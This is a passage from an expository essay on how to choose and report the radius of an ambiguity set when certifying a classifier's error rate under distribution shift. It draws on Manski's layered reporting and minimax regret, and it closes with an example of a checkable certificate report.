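The owner can also publish the worst-case error at every radius instead of choosing one. This curve depends on $P$ and the classifier, not on $Q$, so publishing it commits the owner to no claim about $Q$. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) recommends sensitivity analysis on these grounds, to avoid treating an assumption as simply true or false. Its procedure computes how the range of possible effects widens as the analyst relaxes the assumption.

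Manski calls this style of reporting "layered" because it starts with no assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. In 1998 Manski and Daniel Nagin used it to study whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend than treating them outside an institution. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, they could draw only weak conclusions. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges choose whatever sentence minimizes it, but would reduce reoffending if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk. Readers could then see that the dispute was largely about how judges behave.

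A layered report for the running classifier, with 95% confidence over the draw of the test cases, would look like this:

| Assumption about deployment | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.11 | 7.2% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.034 | 5.0% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.01 | 3.7% |
| $Q=P$ | 2.25% |

Without such a table, two evaluators could pick radii of 0.01 and 0.05 and report opposite verdicts. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". In 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health care law would cut the federal deficit by \$138 billion, while one of its former directors predicted an increase of \$562 billion. Each gave a single number, and the gap came from their assumptions. The two evaluators likewise agree about the classifier and disagree only about how much shift to expect in deployment.

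The owner can't decide whether to deploy from the curve alone, however. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman objecting in 1988 that "the client needs a point". Manski instead keeps the range and uses a decision rule designed for ranges, such as minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

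Suppose a 5% error rate is the classifier's break-even point instead of a hard limit, and ignore sampling error. At a chi-square radius of 0.1, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 6.4%. The largest possible regret is 1.4 points for deploying and 5 points for withholding, so the owner deploys. The decision changes when the worst-case error rate passes 10%, at a radius of about 0.33. If any $Q$ is possible, the regret from deploying could reach 95 points, and the owner withholds. The decision rule raises the radius at which the owner would withhold, but the owner still has to judge whether $Q$ could be that far away.

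### What data can rule out

Data from more than one setting can show that an assumed limit is too small. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) gives an example with two site characteristics, such as the interest rate and the size of loans. Both are low in one trial and high in another, where the treatment effect is 1.2 units larger. An analyst wants to predict the effect at a site where only the interest rate is high.

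The contributions of the two characteristics must add up to 1.2, but many pairs do. If neither contribution can exceed $M$ in size, the interest rate's contribution lies between $1.2-M$ and $M$, which is 0.2 to 1 when $M=1$. Once $M$ exceeds 1.2, the analyst no longer knows whether the contribution is positive or negative. If $M$ is below 0.6, no pair adds up to 1.2, so the data rule out that limit. The data can't rule out any $M$ of 0.6 or more, and bigger trials at the same two sites wouldn't help.

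Boyarsky and colleagues face the same problem when they predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Six sites give at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine site-level terms, so the data leave at least four combinations of those terms undetermined.

*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses the term "falsification point" for how far an assumption must be relaxed before the data no longer refute it. In one of its examples, the data refute exact statistical independence and every relaxation of it below 0.1. With data from $P$ alone, the falsification point is zero, because the data are consistent even with $Q=P$.

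Labelled deployment cases can rule out radii that are too small. Suppose the owner of the running classifier labels 500 random deployment cases and finds 30 errors. The exact lower 95% limit on the deployment error rate is about 4.35%. An increase to that rate from at most 2.25% requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.02, so the owner can reject every smaller radius with at least 90% confidence.

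If there are only 12 errors, the upper limit is about 3.9%, and the classifier meets the 5% requirement without any radius. This result covers only the period the 500 cases came from. To extend it, the owner has to assume that little will change before the next labelled sample, which is easier to defend for a month than for five years. Frequent labelling shortens the period this assumption has to cover, but the tolerable chi-square radius around the new sample is only about 0.0035, compared with 0.034 around the original one, because 500 cases leave more sampling error and the observed rate is slightly higher.

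### Learning from past shifts

Researchers who develop these methods disagree about whether anyone can choose a radius on principle. Namkoong and colleagues call choosing a plausible size for the shift one of the biggest challenges in using worst-case measures. Li and colleagues (2026) find that principled calibration is difficult for both robust optimization and satisficing when the analyst knows nothing about the shift.

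Other papers are more confident. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) presents a "principled, data-driven procedure" for choosing the radius. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets it from the estimated likelihood of different shifts and reports that the model performs well even when those estimates are imprecise. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that a radius should be calibrated, not "merely large".

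Most of this disagreement arises because each radius has to cover something different. The multi-source procedure covers the barycentre, a kind of average, of the distributions that supplied the data, and its radius shrinks to zero as the samples grow. It gives no guarantee about a later $Q$. The logistic regression method needs someone who knows the application to estimate how likely each shift is, and good performance in tests doesn't guarantee that $Q$ lies in the set. The third method learns from past forecast errors, so it depends on future errors resembling them.

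*Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) states that kind of resemblance as a formal assumption that shifts have "no momentum", meaning the latest change is uncorrelated with the one before. Suppose the share of hard cases has risen from 6% to 8% and then to 10% over two years. Those rises are consistent with both this assumption and a steady trend. If each year's change is equally likely to be a rise or a fall of 2 points, the share will typically move by about 4.5 points in five years. A rise of that size would take the classifier's error rate from 2% to about 2.45%. If the trend continues instead, the share will reach 20% and the error rate 3%.

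A longer record could tell them apart, because momentum would show up as correlation between successive changes. This improves on a bare radius because the owner can check part of the assumption against past data. The owner still has to assume that the pattern will continue, and the method requires the range of possible inputs to stay the same, which excludes a new scanner.

### When the radius does some work

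A radius merely restates the conclusion for error rates over a joint ball, but not for losses that take many values. Suppose one model makes a \$100 mistake on 2% of cases and another makes a \$10 mistake on 20%. Both cost \$2 per case on average. At a chi-square radius of 0.01, the worst-case average is \$3.40 for the first and \$2.40 for the second, because the first model's costs vary more.

If the limit is \$3, the models get different verdicts under the same assumption about $Q$, because they differ in a way that isn't visible in their average cost. Structured sets can also distinguish models with the same error rate. Two classifiers with 2% error can tolerate very different covariate shifts, and the classifier that used laboratory tests could not exceed 4.3% error under any change in testing policy.

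The owner can separate the claim about deployment from the calculation about the model, though this doesn't make any particular radius more credible. A hospital with ten models can decide once how much its mix of patients might change, then apply the answer to all ten. This doesn't help when the models are compared by error rate over a ball around the joint distribution, because the radius then never changes how they rank.

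### Radii picked because they pass

Manski uses the phrase "conflating science and advocacy" for choosing a conclusion first and then finding assumptions that imply it. A free choice of radius makes this easy. Any classifier whose 95% limit is below 5% passes at some positive radius. One with a limit of 4.9% passes at a chi-square radius of 0.00002, and its owner could truthfully advertise a certificate that holds under distribution shift. An owner who has settled on a radius of 0.01 can instead choose a divergence that lets the classifier pass. Of the four f-divergences compared earlier, only squared Hellinger makes the classifier in the running example fail at that radius.

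For the running classifier, the owner can choose the radius after seeing the whole curve of bounds without invalidating the 95% confidence. The bounds at every radius hold if the true error rate under $P$ is at most 2.25%. An analyst who estimates each point separately has to account for this choice. Mansouri recommends fixing a grid of sensitivity values in advance and dividing the permitted failure probability among them.

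If the owner chose the radius because the classifier passes at that radius, the choice carries no information about deployment, so it gives no reason to believe that $Q$ lies in the ball.

Fixing the radius before the test is a common safeguard. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) advises asking subject experts for a plausible range of sensitivity parameters before analysing the data, or covering all possible values if severe violations could occur. This stops anyone from fitting the range to the result. But an owner who expects about 2% errors can work out beforehand that a chi-square radius of 0.001 will almost certainly pass. An early choice can also be wrong, and Mansouri warns that a range that excludes the truth can produce misleading assurances.

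Who chooses the radius, and by what rule, therefore matters more. A reviewer who gains nothing from a pass could set it, or a hospital could use the largest shift among its past sites for every model it tests. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues choose radii after seeing results, but they search in the safe direction, for a radius at which the certified cost covers the true cost in the required share of trials. If no radius on their initial grid is enough, they keep doubling the largest one until they meet the target or the ball includes every possible distribution. This approach needs outcomes from the population the certificate is about, so it can't set a radius for a future shift.

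Publishing the radius at which the certificate fails avoids having to choose one, and the owner can then tune that number only by changing the measure.

### What a checkable report contains

A reader can't check a certificate from the bound and the radius alone. The table shows a fuller report for the classifier in the running example, with an invented source for the radius.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
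| Test data | 10,000 cases, 200 errors; sites, dates, labelling method and excluded cases listed |
| Loss and limit | Wrong or right; at most 5% errors |
| Ambiguity set | All $Q$ on inputs and labels with chi-square divergence from $P$ of at most 0.01, using $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ |
| Bound and confidence | 3.7%; 95% over the draw of the test cases |
| Radius at which the certificate fails | 0.034 |
| Source of the radius | Largest change in patient mix among 19 past sites; an outside reviewer chose this rule before the test |
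| Known gaps | Images that can't occur under $P$; no evidence on changes in diagnosis for a given scan |
| What would refute the radius | A lower 95% limit on deployment error above 3.7%, such as 30 errors in 500 cases |
| Next labelled sample | In three months |

The convention for the divergence matters because under the halved version a radius of 0.01 would allow an error rate of 4.3%. The entry for the source should also state whether the radius comes with a guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes, for example, that a Wasserstein radius derived from conformal prediction is a useful starting point but doesn't generally guarantee that the ball contains the unknown distribution.

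A reader can use these entries to find the weak point in the example. The 19 past sites provide evidence about changes in the mix of patients, but the ball must also contain any change in which diagnosis is correct for a given scan. A reader who expects a new strain of the disease has a specific reason to reject the radius, even though every calculation in the table is correct.
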